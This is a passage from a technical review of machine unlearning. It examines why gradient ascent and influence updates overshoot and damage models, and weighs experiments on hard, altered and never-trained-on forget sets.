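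Chen and colleagues also argue that curvature hardly matters in a single step, but they derive this for a step that descends the loss on the same retained example. With a step size of 0.0001 and curvatures below 200, which they consider typical, the curvature term in that case is less than 1 percent of the first term. For an ascent step at an exact minimum, the first term is only r times as large. With r = 0.002 and a curvature of 200, the curvature term would then be five times as large as the first.

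Weight decay can reverse the sign of the first term as well. It adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average training loss to keep the weights small. Training then ends where n_F g + n_R g_R + nλθ = 0, with n = n_F + n_R, and the first term becomes

$$-\eta\, r\,\|g\|^2-\eta\,\frac{n}{n_R}\,\lambda\,\theta\cdot g$$

Scaling up a network's weights usually makes it more confident, which lowers the loss on examples it already gets right. For such examples θ·g is negative, so the new part is positive. Larger weights would lower the loss on both the forget set and the retain set, but the penalty holds them down. Ascent shrinks them further, which pushes up the loss on both sets. The total changes sign once λ|θ·g| exceeds (n_F/n)‖g‖², which is a low threshold when the forget set is small.

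### Why repeated steps speed up

Approximate unlearning usually takes many steps, and the gradient changes along the way. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient grows with the size of the residual, the factor p_k(x) − y_k in the last-layer gradient given earlier. For the correct label, that size is 0.01 when the network assigns the label a probability of 0.99, and 0.5 when it assigns a probability of 0.5. Other things being equal, the gradient is 50 times as large in the second case.

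Ascent steps get longer as they proceed because each one increases the residual, whereas training steps get shorter because training reduces it. Take a hypothetical classifier with two labels, and suppose each ascent step lowers the correct label's lead in raw score by 0.1 times the residual. Starting from 99 percent confidence, the classifier takes about 925 steps to fall to 90 percent. It takes about 100 more to reach 50 percent, and about 30 more after that to reach 10 percent.

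A hard example that starts at 50 percent skips the slow phase. After 100 steps its probability is about 0.01 percent, while the example that started at 99 percent is still at 98.9 percent. By then the hard example's residual is close to 1 and stays there, so ascent continues at full strength on an example the model has already forgotten. If someone tunes the number of steps on well-fitted examples and uses the same number on hard ones, the total update for the hard ones will be much larger.

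Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, ran a comparison that helps isolate this effect. They trained a language model on the retain loss and either subtracted the forget-set loss (ascent) or added it (descent), with various weights on the forget set. At every weight they tried, ascent moved the model further from the original and harmed its answers on other topics more. Reversing a step doesn't change the curvature term in the expansion above, so curvature can't explain the difference in the first step. Growing residuals can explain it over many steps, although a positive dot product between the gradients of the two losses might contribute.

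Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, work out what unchecked ascent does to the weights. If the network gives label j the raw score z_j, the loss for the correct label y is

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\,z_j-z_y}\Bigr)$$

This can grow forever only if the gap between some wrong label's score and the correct label's score grows without limit, so the scores must also grow without limit. The last layer computes the scores by multiplying its weights by the features it receives. If those features stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If the features don't stay bounded, the last layer's gradient reaches arbitrarily high values.

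Another theorem extends the result about growing gradients to earlier layers. It assumes, among other things, that the layers in between never completely block the backward signal. The proof appears to need a stronger assumption, because a signal that is never completely blocked can still fade toward zero. All of these results also assume that ascent drives the loss to infinity. They describe the limit of a run that is never stopped and give no rate for the early steps.

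Measurements by Garg and colleagues fill some of that gap. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model is trained on the biographies of 200 invented authors and then made to unlearn some of them. They unlearned 10 percent of the authors from Phi-1.5, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set at the same time. They updated only small add-on matrices called adapters.

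Over 1,000 steps, gradient norms in the model's feedforward layers, which process each word separately, reached about 100,000. The norms of these layers' components grew to 280 times their initial values, or 245 times with a method that uses Fisher information to choose the adapters' starting values. The attention layers, which combine information from different words, were much more stable. Training on the retain set throughout evidently didn't prevent the growth.

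### Limiting the weights or the loss

Garg and colleagues leave the loss unbounded and instead limit the adapter's weight change by passing every entry through a sine function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Gradient norms then stayed between 10 and 100. The benchmark's utility score, which measures how well the model answers questions outside the forget set, was 0.52 after unlearning, the same as for the original and retrained models. With ordinary adapters, the score was 0.28.

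Among other ways of limiting the adapters, two smooth bounded functions, tanh and the sigmoid, left utility at 0.48 and 0.47, while cutting off weights outside −1.5 to 1.5 left it at 0.35. An unbounded function left it at 0.02. Bounding the adapters seems to help, but the cutoff result means it isn't the whole explanation. The paper's figures for how well the model forgot are less consistent. The score for the sine version is 0.94 in one table and averages 0.72 over five runs in another, and the score for tanh is 0.34 in one place and 0.02 in another.

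Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, change the loss itself so that pushing an example further brings less and less reward. Their method multiplies each example's ascent gradient by

$$\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

where p is the current probability of the answer to be forgotten, p₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting. The factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth. As β approaches zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent.

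For logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single layer, they prove that ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. With the bounded loss, the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The theorem requires the forgotten inputs to be nearly perpendicular to one another, so it doesn't apply to a set of very similar examples. It also covers only distance from the original model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues separately prove that ascent can move the model away from the retrained model when the forget and retain sets overlap.

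When Zhang and colleagues unlearned 1 percent of the fictional authors in TOFU, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model on the sixth step and then deteriorated rapidly. The best stopping point varied from case to case with no clear pattern. The bounded loss was much more stable but still damaged the model. In the results Garg and colleagues list for forgetting 10 percent of the authors, it reduced Phi-1.5's utility from 0.52 to 0.37, while plain ascent reduced it to 0.00.

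A simpler remedy is to take smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set. Tran and Woo (2026) do this in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* and prove an upper bound on the remaining retain-set error for bowl-shaped losses. The bound contains the square of the ascent weight, much as the curvature term above contains the square of the step size. Another option is clipping, which caps the length of each gradient. The experiment with 25 handwritten digits includes a test of it.

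### Why the influence update goes wrong elsewhere

The influence update moves the weights by rH⁻¹g, so it divides the gradient by the curvature instead of using a fixed step size. If g lies in a direction with curvature κ, the move has length r‖g‖/κ. With r = 0.002 and a gradient of length 50, the length is 0.01 when κ = 10 and 1 when κ = 0.1. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01 would move the weights by 0.5 in both cases.

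If the loss is quadratic and the curvature is exactly right, this update can't overshoot. It lowers the retain loss by r²‖g‖²/(2κ), or 0.05 in the flatter direction. But if someone estimates the curvature there as 0.01 when it is really 0.1, the update has length 10, which is ten times too long, and the retain loss rises by 4 instead of falling by 0.05. The same absolute error of 0.09 at a curvature of 10 would make almost no difference.

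Deep networks have many such flat directions. A Hessian with zero curvature in some directions is degenerate, meaning it has no inverse, and *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) identifies this as a main obstacle to using the method on trained networks. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) explains that when the curvature is negative in some direction, the quadratic approximation has no lowest point, because its value keeps falling as the step gets longer. Cubic regularization, which adds a penalty on the cube of the step length, restores a lowest point and keeps the step finite.

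High curvature makes gradient ascent dangerous but shortens the influence update, while a long gradient lengthens the steps of both methods. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ma and colleagues, both methods did far more damage with condensed images than with ordinary ones, which fits long gradients better than high curvature alone. This evidence is weak because errors in estimating the Hessian could instead have caused the influence update's damage.

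## Twenty-five handwritten digits: ordinary images against hard ones

Ma and colleagues' attacker has to get specially built images into the training set, but Jasiorski and colleagues asked how much harm someone can do just by choosing which existing training images to delete. In their most striking case, a small network that reads MNIST digits had to unlearn 25 images. An influence update left it with a mean accuracy of 90.89 percent when all 25 showed the digit 7, but only 10.89 percent, about what guessing would achieve, when they were the 25 images with the worst logits.

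The team set aside 30 percent of the training images as possible replacements and trained on the rest. If they started from the usual 60,000 images, the 25 images were about 0.06 percent of the training data. They ran each approximate method five times, using the same listed settings for both forget sets.

| | 25 sevens | 25 worst logits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.02% | 99.02% |
| Retrained model | 98.87% | 98.72% |
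| Influence update, mean | 90.89% | 10.89% |
| Fisher noise, mean | 84.28% | 82.37% |
| Overshoot, influence update | 7.98 points | 87.83 points |
| Overshoot, Fisher noise | 14.59 points | 16.35 points |

Lost information explains almost none of this. Retraining without the hard images lowered accuracy by only 0.30 points, which could be chance, since two training runs on the same data can differ by about as much.

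### Why only one method depends on the choice of images

The influence update multiplies the summed gradient of the forget set by the inverse Hessian, so a gradient 100 times as long gives an update 100 times as long. Suppose the network assigns the correct label a probability of 99.9 percent for a typical 7 and 2 percent for a badly fitted image. The residuals are then 0.001 and 0.98, and the second image's gradient is likely to be hundreds of times longer. Since the harm from curvature grows with the square of the update's length, unlearning 25 badly fitted images could plausibly ruin the network's accuracy even if unlearning 25 typical ones barely affects it.

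The formula that Jasiorski's team print complicates this reading. It omits the minus sign mentioned earlier and the factor 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Omitting 1/n makes the step about 42,000 times too long. Tuning can compensate for that, but not for the missing minus sign. If their code follows the printed formula, it trained the network harder on the 25 images instead of unlearning them. Large gradients would still have produced large, damaging updates, but the experiment would be weaker evidence about unlearning.

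Fisher-noise unlearning works quite differently. Golatkar and colleagues first derived a Newton step followed by random noise. For deep networks they found that their simplified Fisher matrix, which has one entry per weight, was too crude for the step but good enough for the noise. They therefore kept only the noise:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i+\sigma F_i^{-1/4}\,b_i$$

Here b_i is a random number from a standard normal distribution, σ sets the overall noise level, and F_i is the weight's Fisher information on the retain set. A weight with 10,000 times as much Fisher information gets a tenth as much noise. Weights that matter little to the retain set get more noise because they may hold traces of the forgotten data.

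If the Fisher information stands in for the curvature, the expected rise in the retain loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\sum_i\sqrt{F_i}$$

The method doesn't use the gradients of the forget set, so the choice of images to forget matters only because they are missing from the retain set. Two retain sets of some 42,000 images that differ in at most 50 have nearly the same Fisher information, so the method should do about the same damage whichever 25 images it removes. The observed difference of 1.9 points is consistent with this, since it is smaller than the standard deviations across runs, which were 4.4 and 7.9 points.

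Even so, the noise can hurt accuracy. When Golatkar's team used it to remove 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class, test error was 19.8 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for the retrained model.

### One digit against several

The ordinary images were all 7s, while the hard ones came from several classes, and this difference alone could account for much of the gap in accuracy. About a tenth of MNIST's test images are 7s, so even a network that misclassified every 7 but was otherwise unaffected would lose only about ten points and still score about 89 percent.

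The influence update left accuracy at 90.89 percent, close to that floor. The same seems to have happened on CIFAR-10, where unlearning 25 pictures of deer left accuracy at 80.30 percent, 10.7 points below the retrained model, with a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. In both cases, the update may have destroyed most of the model's ability to recognize the class. Accuracy for each digit would show whether it did so on the handwritten digits, but the paper doesn't report it. When the hard images came from several classes, the damage was not limited in this way. The team also didn't try the obvious control of unlearning 25 ordinary images spread over all ten digits.

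The paper also never defines "worst logits", which could mean the lowest raw score for the correct label or the smallest lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. Under either reading, the set probably includes some misclassified or mislabeled digits.

The reported standard deviation for the hard images, 21.1 points, can't be right. One of the five runs scored 11.71 percent, and the mean is 10.89, so the other four scores must add up to about 42.7. The standard deviation would be largest if one of those four runs scored 42.7 and the other three scored zero, and even then it would be only 18.5 points. A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure, but that is a guess.

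### Shorter updates did less damage

Another set of runs tests the effect of length more directly. Jasiorski's team removed random images from CIFAR-10 with influence updates and varied a setting called "Max Norm". They don't define it, but the name suggests a cap on the length of each update or gradient, known as clipping.

| Cap | Accuracy after removing 5% | Accuracy after removing 10% |
|---|---|---|
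| 5 | 16.5% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 27.4% | not run |
| 2 | 76.5% | not run |
| 1 | 88.3% | 86.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.6% | 94.0% |

The original network scored 95.3 percent, and retraining without the images barely changed that. In the first series, accuracy rose steeply as the cap came down, then fell at the last step. The run with a cap of 5 also used a depth of seven instead of five, where depth is the number of terms in the sum that approximates the inverse Hessian. The second series is a cleaner comparison because its three runs share all their other listed settings, and its accuracy rose at every step.

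Each figure seems to come from a single run, and other settings also affected accuracy. One is the scale, a divisor that keeps the approximation stable. Raising it from 75 to 500 in the first series, with the cap held at 1, lowered accuracy from 88.3 to 69.2 percent. Chance or the effect of another setting could therefore explain the reversal at 0.5, but probably not a fall from 88 to 16 percent.

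Five terms of the series only roughly approximate dividing by the curvature, so these updates probably resembled ordinary gradient steps. The runs are good evidence that long updates destroy accuracy, even when the forget set is random. They don't show that hard images produce long updates, because the team reports no update lengths for the 25 digits. Accuracy may also have been high at low caps because the model forgot very little. The accuracy on the deleted images would show whether it did, but the paper omits that too.

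### Random deletions can be ruinous too

Fisher noise did far worse on large random deletions than on the 25 digits. After it removed 5 percent of the data, accuracy was roughly at chance level, at 10.1 percent on MNIST, 10.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 33.5 percent on AFHQ, a collection of animal faces in three classes. Changing the noise level, the batch sizes or the clipping didn't help. The retrained models lost almost no accuracy, so overshoot accounted for nearly all of the drop.

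The team processed the deletions in small batches, one after another. If each batch adds fresh noise, the variances add up and the expected damage grows with the number of batches. This would explain how a method can keep its accuracy after one request to delete 25 images but lose it after deleting thousands of typical ones.

Accuracy after influence updates depends heavily on the settings. It was 97.8 percent after removing a random 5 percent of MNIST, or about 3,000 images, and 90.9 percent after removing 25 sevens. The random deletions ran with a cap of 1 and a far shorter series, so the two results aren't a fair comparison of the images.

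### Repair by further training

Jasiorski's team also tried to repair the damaged networks by training them further on the retain set. In most variants, they added 25 replacement images from the reserve. For each method, they started from the run closest to the mean.

| Forget set and method | Before repair | Best after one epoch | Best after longer repair | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST sevens, influence | 90.16% | 98.97% | 99.03% | 98.87% |
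| MNIST sevens, Fisher | 84.36% | 98.73% | 98.98% | 98.87% |
| CIFAR-10 deer, influence | 80.33% | 90.95% | 91.21% | 90.97% |
| CIFAR-10 deer, Fisher | 66.76% | 90.13% | 91.41% | 90.97% |
| MNIST worst logits, Fisher | 78.19% | 98.71% | 98.90% | 98.72% |
| MNIST worst logits, influence | 11.71% | 74.73% | 92.65% | 98.72% |

The longer repair took five epochs on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. Replacements that resembled the deleted images usually made little difference. Training on the retain set alone sometimes gave the best result, so that set evidently still contained the information needed for the repair.

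The network in the last row is the exception. It stayed at least six points below the retrained model through five epochs, half the length of its original training. Small networks that start from random weights usually pass 95 percent on MNIST within an epoch or two. The influence update apparently left this network with weights that were a worse starting point than random ones, as a very large update might.

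### A comparison with a hundred images

*Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled test, comparing 100 random training images with 100 that pose a high privacy risk because an attacker can reconstruct them from the network's gradients. Such images tend to be atypical or ambiguous. The table shows accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18 that started at 94.59 percent.

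| Method | 100 random images | 100 high-risk images |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.85% | 95.35% |
| Gradient ascent | 94.50% | 85.19% |
| Training on random labels | 94.28% | 94.24% |
| Further training on the retain set | 90.30% | 90.71% |

Only gradient ascent did much more damage with the high-risk images, and all of the extra damage was overshoot. The result was similar when Chen and colleagues chose images by how easily an attacker can tell they were in the training set (86.86 percent accuracy, against 94.38 for random images). On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, ascent's extra accuracy loss was between 3 and 8 points.

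The large-update explanation also fits the other methods. Further training on the retain set never uses the forget set's gradients. Random labels give even an easy image a large residual, because the network's confident prediction no longer matches the label, so easy and hard images change the weights by similar amounts.

The two groups differed surprisingly little at the start. Chen's team list average scores for each CIFAR-10 class, and these scores appear to be probabilities of the correct label. For most classes they are about 0.998 for the high-risk images and 0.999 for the random ones. If so, the residuals of the high-risk images are roughly two to three times as large as those of the random images in most classes, and ten times as large in one.

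Even a doubling of the starting residual can matter, because ascent speeds up as it goes. In the two-label classifier described earlier, the number of steps before confidence collapses is roughly inversely proportional to the starting residual, so doubling the residual roughly halves the number of steps. The accuracies on the forgotten images are consistent with this. When ascent stopped, it had hardly begun to affect the random images. The network still classified all 100 of them correctly but only 84 of the high-risk ones, while the retrained models classified 98 of the random images and 80 of the high-risk ones correctly.

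Chen's team call the high-risk images easier to forget because accuracy on them falls further. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) instead treat a higher privacy loss as a sign that an example is harder to unlearn by further training. Privacy loss limits how far a model trained with the example can differ from one retrained without it. An example can be both easy to forget and hard to unlearn if the model's prediction for it changes readily but must change a lot to match the retrained model's.

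### Images near the decision boundary

In *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how hard images could harm easy ones. They divide the forget set into boundary images, on which the network has low confidence, and normal images. Boundary images have much larger gradients, so they determine most of an update that averages over the whole set. For normal images, the weights lie in a flat region of the loss, where small changes barely affect it. An update that suits the boundary images can move the weights out of this region to where the loss on normal images rises steeply.

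The two-label classifier illustrates such a region. At 99 percent confidence, the correct label leads by 4.6 in raw score. Reducing that lead by 2.3 raises the loss by only 0.09, but a second reduction of 2.3 adds 0.60 and a third adds 1.70. Li's argument concerns normal images in the forget set, but retained images depend on the same weights, so the same shift would also hurt predictions on them.

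The two theorems behind the argument are qualitative. According to the first, boundary images influence the weights more because their gradients are longer, but this inference leaves out the inverse Hessian. According to the second, applying the same update to all images makes the model forget normal images too much and boundary images too little, but the theorem gives no bound on either effect.

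Li's team built an unlearning method on this idea. It makes the network less confident about normal images and moves its predictions for each boundary image toward those for the most similar other class, then trains the network on the retain set. They tested it by unlearning 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. Test accuracy was 82.08 percent, compared with 80.61 percent for the retrained model, and accuracy on the forget set was 82.25 percent, compared with 81.24 percent. Unlearning the same images with an influence update gave a test accuracy of 71.20 percent.

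When Li and colleagues treated every image as normal, accuracy on the forget set stayed at 95.62 percent, and when they treated every image as boundary, it stayed at 98.80 percent. Test accuracy was slightly higher in both cases, at 82.59 and 83.73 percent. Uniform treatment therefore led to too little forgetting and showed no sign of the extra harm the theory predicts, though the later training could have hidden it. Without that training, test accuracy under the full method was 73.43 percent. Li and colleagues never unlearned boundary images alone, which would have tested the theory directly.

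Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, raise a similar concern about outliers, whose large gradients they think could destroy most of what a model has learned. To address this, they start by penalizing the length of each example's gradient during training. When they then unlearned 587 outliers from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the model's accuracy ended 1.41 points from the retrained model's. The gap was 0.09 points when they unlearned a random 5 percent of the images, about five times as many. Of the three other methods they tried on the outliers, two had smaller gaps than with random images and one had a larger gap.

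### Unlearning one image at a time

Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-Level Difficulty*, removed single images from ResNet-18 networks and measured how far the weights moved. They gave each image an ease score that combines the change in the network's prediction for that image with the effect on test images. For gradient ascent and two related methods, the score correlated with test accuracy at between 0.91 and nearly 1.00, so it mostly ranks images by how little their removal reduced accuracy. The table shows the score's correlation with the size of the weight change.

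| Method | SVHN | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.79 | −0.72 | −0.61 |
| NegGrad (ascent plus training on the retain set) | −0.57 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| SCRUB (moves away from the original model's predictions on the forget set only) | −0.81 | −0.64 | −0.77 |
| SalUn (wrong labels, changes to selected weights only) | +0.36 | +0.26 | −0.18 |

With the first three methods, removals that moved the weights further did more harm. SalUn did not show this pattern, perhaps because it limits which weights can change. The correlation can't show that the distance caused the harm, since a longer run gives every kind of damage more time to build up.

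Rizwan and colleagues found no clear relation between the score and an image's distance from the decision boundary, whether they measured that distance by the smallest change to the image that flips the prediction or in the network's last layer. The number of similar images in the training set didn't matter either. A difference in procedure could explain why these results seem to contradict Li's account. Rizwan's team updated the model until its prediction on the image to be forgotten changed. A hard image starts close to that point and may need only a few large steps, while an easy one needs many steps that start small and grow. A fixed update, like the one Jasiorski's team used, has no such stopping point, so a hard image's large gradient takes full effect.

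## Unlearning images the model was never trained on

The condensed images, hard digits and high-risk photographs were all in the training data, so the model could have learned something from them. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead had image classifiers unlearn 10 to 100 altered images that had never been in the training set. In the worst cases, accuracy on held-out images fell to 3.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 percent on the much larger ImageNet collection.

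If the images to be unlearned were never in the training set, the right response is to do nothing. Removing them leaves the training set unchanged, so the original model is already a valid retrained model, and any accuracy lost to unlearning is overshoot.

### One step of gradient ascent

The CIFAR-10 model was a ResNet-18 from a 2023 unlearning competition, and the ImageNet model was a ResNeXt-50, a related design. Huang's team drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 training images at random, kept their labels, and altered their pixels so that unlearning them would hurt the model's performance on the retain set as much as possible. The altered images look much like the originals. The team then compared a model that had unlearned the originals with one that had unlearned the altered versions.

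The team applied gradient ascent to both models, making one pass over the forget set in batches of up to 128 images. No forget set had more than 100 images, so each run took a single step. The team had chosen the settings to work well on ordinary images. After unlearning the originals, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 98 to 99 percent of the retained images and 87 to 88 percent of the test images correctly.

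The table shows how many more percentage points of held-out accuracy the altered images cost, over five random forget sets of each size.

| Images in forget set | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, worst | ImageNet, mean | ImageNet, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.2 | 82.3 | 34.6 | 78.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 84.7 | 69.3 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

Even the means are close to a worst case, because the team tried many settings for each forget set and kept the most damaging one. The ImageNet figures imply a starting accuracy of about 89 percent, while a ResNeXt-50's first prediction is usually right about 80 percent of the time. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but it is small compared with a fall to 0.4 percent.

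On CIFAR-10, the size of the forget set made almost no difference to the damage. On ImageNet, the damage from unlearning ten images varied between sets with a standard deviation of 35 points, while unlearning a hundred images ruined the model every time. The unlearning step uses the average gradient, so adding images doesn't automatically make the step larger. A larger set has more pixels to adjust, which may be why it did damage more reliably.

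### Could the altered images have held knowledge?

Unlearning the original training images, with the same settings, did little harm. The altered images are near copies of them, so unlearning a copy might also erase what the model learned from its original, but that shared knowledge can't explain a loss of 80 points.

Huang and colleagues also started from images unrelated to the training data, using a weaker search that could observe the model's loss but not its weights. Unlearning ten images that began as CIFAR-100 photographs lowered accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 images by 31 points, and unlearning ten that began as random pixels lowered it by 67. With a hundred images, the drops were 9 and 21 points. These sizes are uncertain because the paper's figures for this search conflict. For images that began as training photographs, the largest drop on CIFAR-10 is 42.1 points in a table and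 89.6 in the text.

Accuracy can therefore collapse without any loss of learned information, but losing information can still matter when the data is real. A model retrained without any pictures of trucks couldn't recognize trucks, so unlearning those pictures would remove that ability however carefully it was done. The altered images also came from a deliberate search for harm, so they are weak evidence of how much damage unlearning a naturally hard or influential example would do.

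### Why the retain-set terms didn't help

Huang's team repeated the test with two variants of gradient ascent meant to protect the retain set. One also trains on retained images, and the other penalizes changes in the model's predictions for them. Neither helped. The worst drops in retained accuracy were 89 to 94 points on CIFAR-10 and 94 to 97 on ImageNet. Images made to harm the model under one method did nearly as much damage under the others.

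However, these protections can do little in a single step. Before the first step, the model's predictions haven't changed, so the penalty on changes and its gradient are both zero. The average gradient on the retained images is also small in a well-trained model. The first step is therefore nearly the same with or without the extra term, which can only start to counteract the damage on the second step. The experiment doesn't show how well such terms would limit or repair the damage in a longer run.

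### A linear model that gets every retained example wrong

Huang and colleagues prove that a similar collapse can happen in a very simple model. Each example x is a list of d random numbers, scaled so that its length is close to 1. Its label y is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a fixed plane it lies. The learning rule multiplies each of the n training examples by its label and adds them up:

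$$\hat h=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i,\qquad \text{prediction for } x=\operatorname{sign}(\hat h\cdot x)$$

To unlearn an example, the rule subtracts its term yx. If the model was trained on that example, this leaves exactly the sum over the retain set, so the result is the retrained model, with no overshoot.

The theorem assumes that d is much larger than n². In so many dimensions, random examples are nearly perpendicular to one another. An example's margin, y(ĥ·x), is positive when the prediction is correct. A training example's own term in ĥ adds about 1 to its margin, and the other terms together add almost nothing, so the model classifies all its training data correctly. The length of ĥ is about √n.

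Now suppose that each of the m examples in the forget set shifts by a small distance ε, in whichever direction makes its term yx point slightly more along ĥ. The shifts all add up, and subtracting the altered terms removes an extra piece of length εm from ĥ. The margin of every retained example becomes roughly

$$1-\frac{\varepsilon m}{\sqrt n}$$

The margins become negative once m exceeds √n/ε, and the model then misclassifies every retained example. With n = 10,000 training examples and shifts of a tenth of an example's length (ε = 0.1), subtracting 1,000 altered examples brings the margins to about zero, and subtracting 2,000 brings them to about −1. Subtracting 2,000 unaltered examples would barely change the margins, because those examples are nearly perpendicular to the retained ones.

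(The published proof describes the new weights as an exact negative multiple of ĥ, which overlooks the original terms that unlearning also subtracts. The conclusion about the retain set still holds.)

The theorem's assumptions are far from the experimental conditions. With 10,000 examples, each example must have about 2.5 billion numbers for the theorem to hold with 95 percent probability. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each. As Huang's team acknowledge, a model trained on so few examples relative to its dimension can't predict new ones well, so the theorem only covers accuracy on the retained data.

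### Length or direction?

The theorem requires many small shifts that add up, but in their experiments Huang and colleagues averaged the gradients and needed only ten images. They suspect that in neural networks, small changes to pixels can cause much larger changes to the gradients, but they didn't measure the gradients' length or direction.

Gradients that grow from step to step can't explain the damage, because there was only one step. The learning rate was also the same, so the average gradient of the altered images must have been larger than that of the originals or pointed in a more harmful direction, or both.

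The direction of the step clearly mattered in one series of runs, where the altered images sharply lowered accuracy on a single chosen class of CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy on the other classes by less than 10 points. A step that was merely too long would probably have hurt all the classes. Huang's team also tried images made for one ResNet-18 on another that was trained separately. Retained accuracy fell by a mean of 48 points with ten images but only 4 with a hundred. Directions that harm one network may be harmless in another, although the gradients could also have been shorter in the second network.

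### Badly chosen training images

A company could avoid unlearning altered images by looking up the closest stored training images and unlearning those instead. For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that users only name what they want forgotten and the provider works out the forget set.

A user could still choose which real images to ask the model to unlearn. To measure the effect of this choice, Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random forget sets of each size from the CIFAR-10 training data. After gradient ascent on the worst set of ten images, the model misclassified 30.9 percent of the retained images, compared with 3.8 percent for a normal set. The risk was greatest with small sets, perhaps because one unusual gradient can dominate an average over ten images.

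When the team instead retrained models, using 500 random selections per size, the choice of images mattered slightly more for *larger* forget sets. Losing information should produce this pattern, since larger sets remove more data, but the effect was small.

### Earlier work on images near the decision boundary

In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already studied altered deletion requests. They call it over-unlearning when a model is less accurate on a class after unlearning altered images of that class than after unlearning the originals. They call images near the decision boundary "more informative" because the model is least certain about them.

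In their main test, the team altered pictures from one class until a VGG network (an older image classifier) was almost undecided about them or barely misclassified them, then made the network unlearn them. They used the first-order update of Warnecke and colleagues, with random noise as the replacement images. The table shows overall test accuracy after the network unlearned half of the class's training images.

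| | Original images | Altered, still classified correctly | Altered, just misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| STL-10 (5,000 training photographs) | 50.2% | 49.5% | 32.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the network then recognized only about 2 percent of airplanes, the class in the unlearning request, compared with about 71 percent after unlearning the originals. Airplanes are a tenth of the test images, so this explains about 7 of the 12 percentage points of accuracy lost. The other 5 came from classes that weren't in the request.

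An airplane picture altered to confuse the network contains no more information about airplanes than the original. Its larger residual is a simpler explanation for the damage, but Hu's team report no gradient lengths that would test this. The effect also depends on the network. Unlearning 400 altered airplanes lowered the VGG network's accuracy by almost 6 points, but a ResNet's by only 1 to 2.5.

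### Language models and other unlearning methods

Huang and colleagues tested only gradient ascent and its two variants, and left language models to later work. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later studied a related problem that can arise without a malicious user. Someone who asks a company to delete personal information can't know which facts its model has learned, so the request may include facts that were not in its training data.

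Kim's team trained a language model with seven billion weights on facts about the invented authors in TOFU. They then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn 100 of those facts, either alone or together with 100 facts it had never been trained on. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answers about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.66 without the unseen facts, and to 0.41 with them. The model forgot the 100 known facts roughly equally well in both cases.

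They also measured gradient alignment, using three automatically generated forget sets. A cosine of 1 would mean the gradients of the unseen facts and the retained facts point in the same direction.

| Share of unseen facts | Cosine with the retained facts' gradient | Rise in loss on retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
| 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Damage rose with alignment, as the overlap explanation predicts. But there are only three sets, and they differ in other ways too.

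The team's main benchmark results are more mixed. After gradient ascent on the actual training facts, the probability of correct answers about other authors was 0.33, compared with 0.53 after ascent on the set that was 91 percent unseen. The bounded loss of Zhang and colleagues also left it lower with the actual facts, at 0.35 compared with 0.45. Adding ordinary training on the retain set to ascent reversed the order, with 0.84 for the actual facts and 0.76 for the mostly unseen set. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the model also forgot much more when it unlearned the actual facts. Unlearning unseen data can add damage, but it isn't always worse than unlearning real training data.

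Altering the data isn't harmful in itself. According to *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025), language-model unlearning can still work when the forget set is noisy, incomplete or watermarked. *Not All Wrong Is Bad* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny et al., 2025) uses altered images to unlearn a random 10 percent of CIFAR-10 while preserving test accuracy. Its method trains the model on the altered images, which lowers the loss on them, whereas gradient ascent raises it.

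A method that receives only the model and the forget set may be unable to tell whether the model ever saw the data. For example, if the model is just an average, training on 3, 4, 5 and 8 gives 5, and so does training on 4, 5 and 6. Unlearning 8 should change the average to 4 in the first case and leave it at 5 in the second, but the method receives the same average and the same 8 both times. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove a similar limit for requests to delete data the model was trained on, where different training sets can produce the same model but very different retrained models. To handle every such request correctly, a model may have to memorize more of its training data than ordinary training preserves.

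## Memorized examples against typical ones

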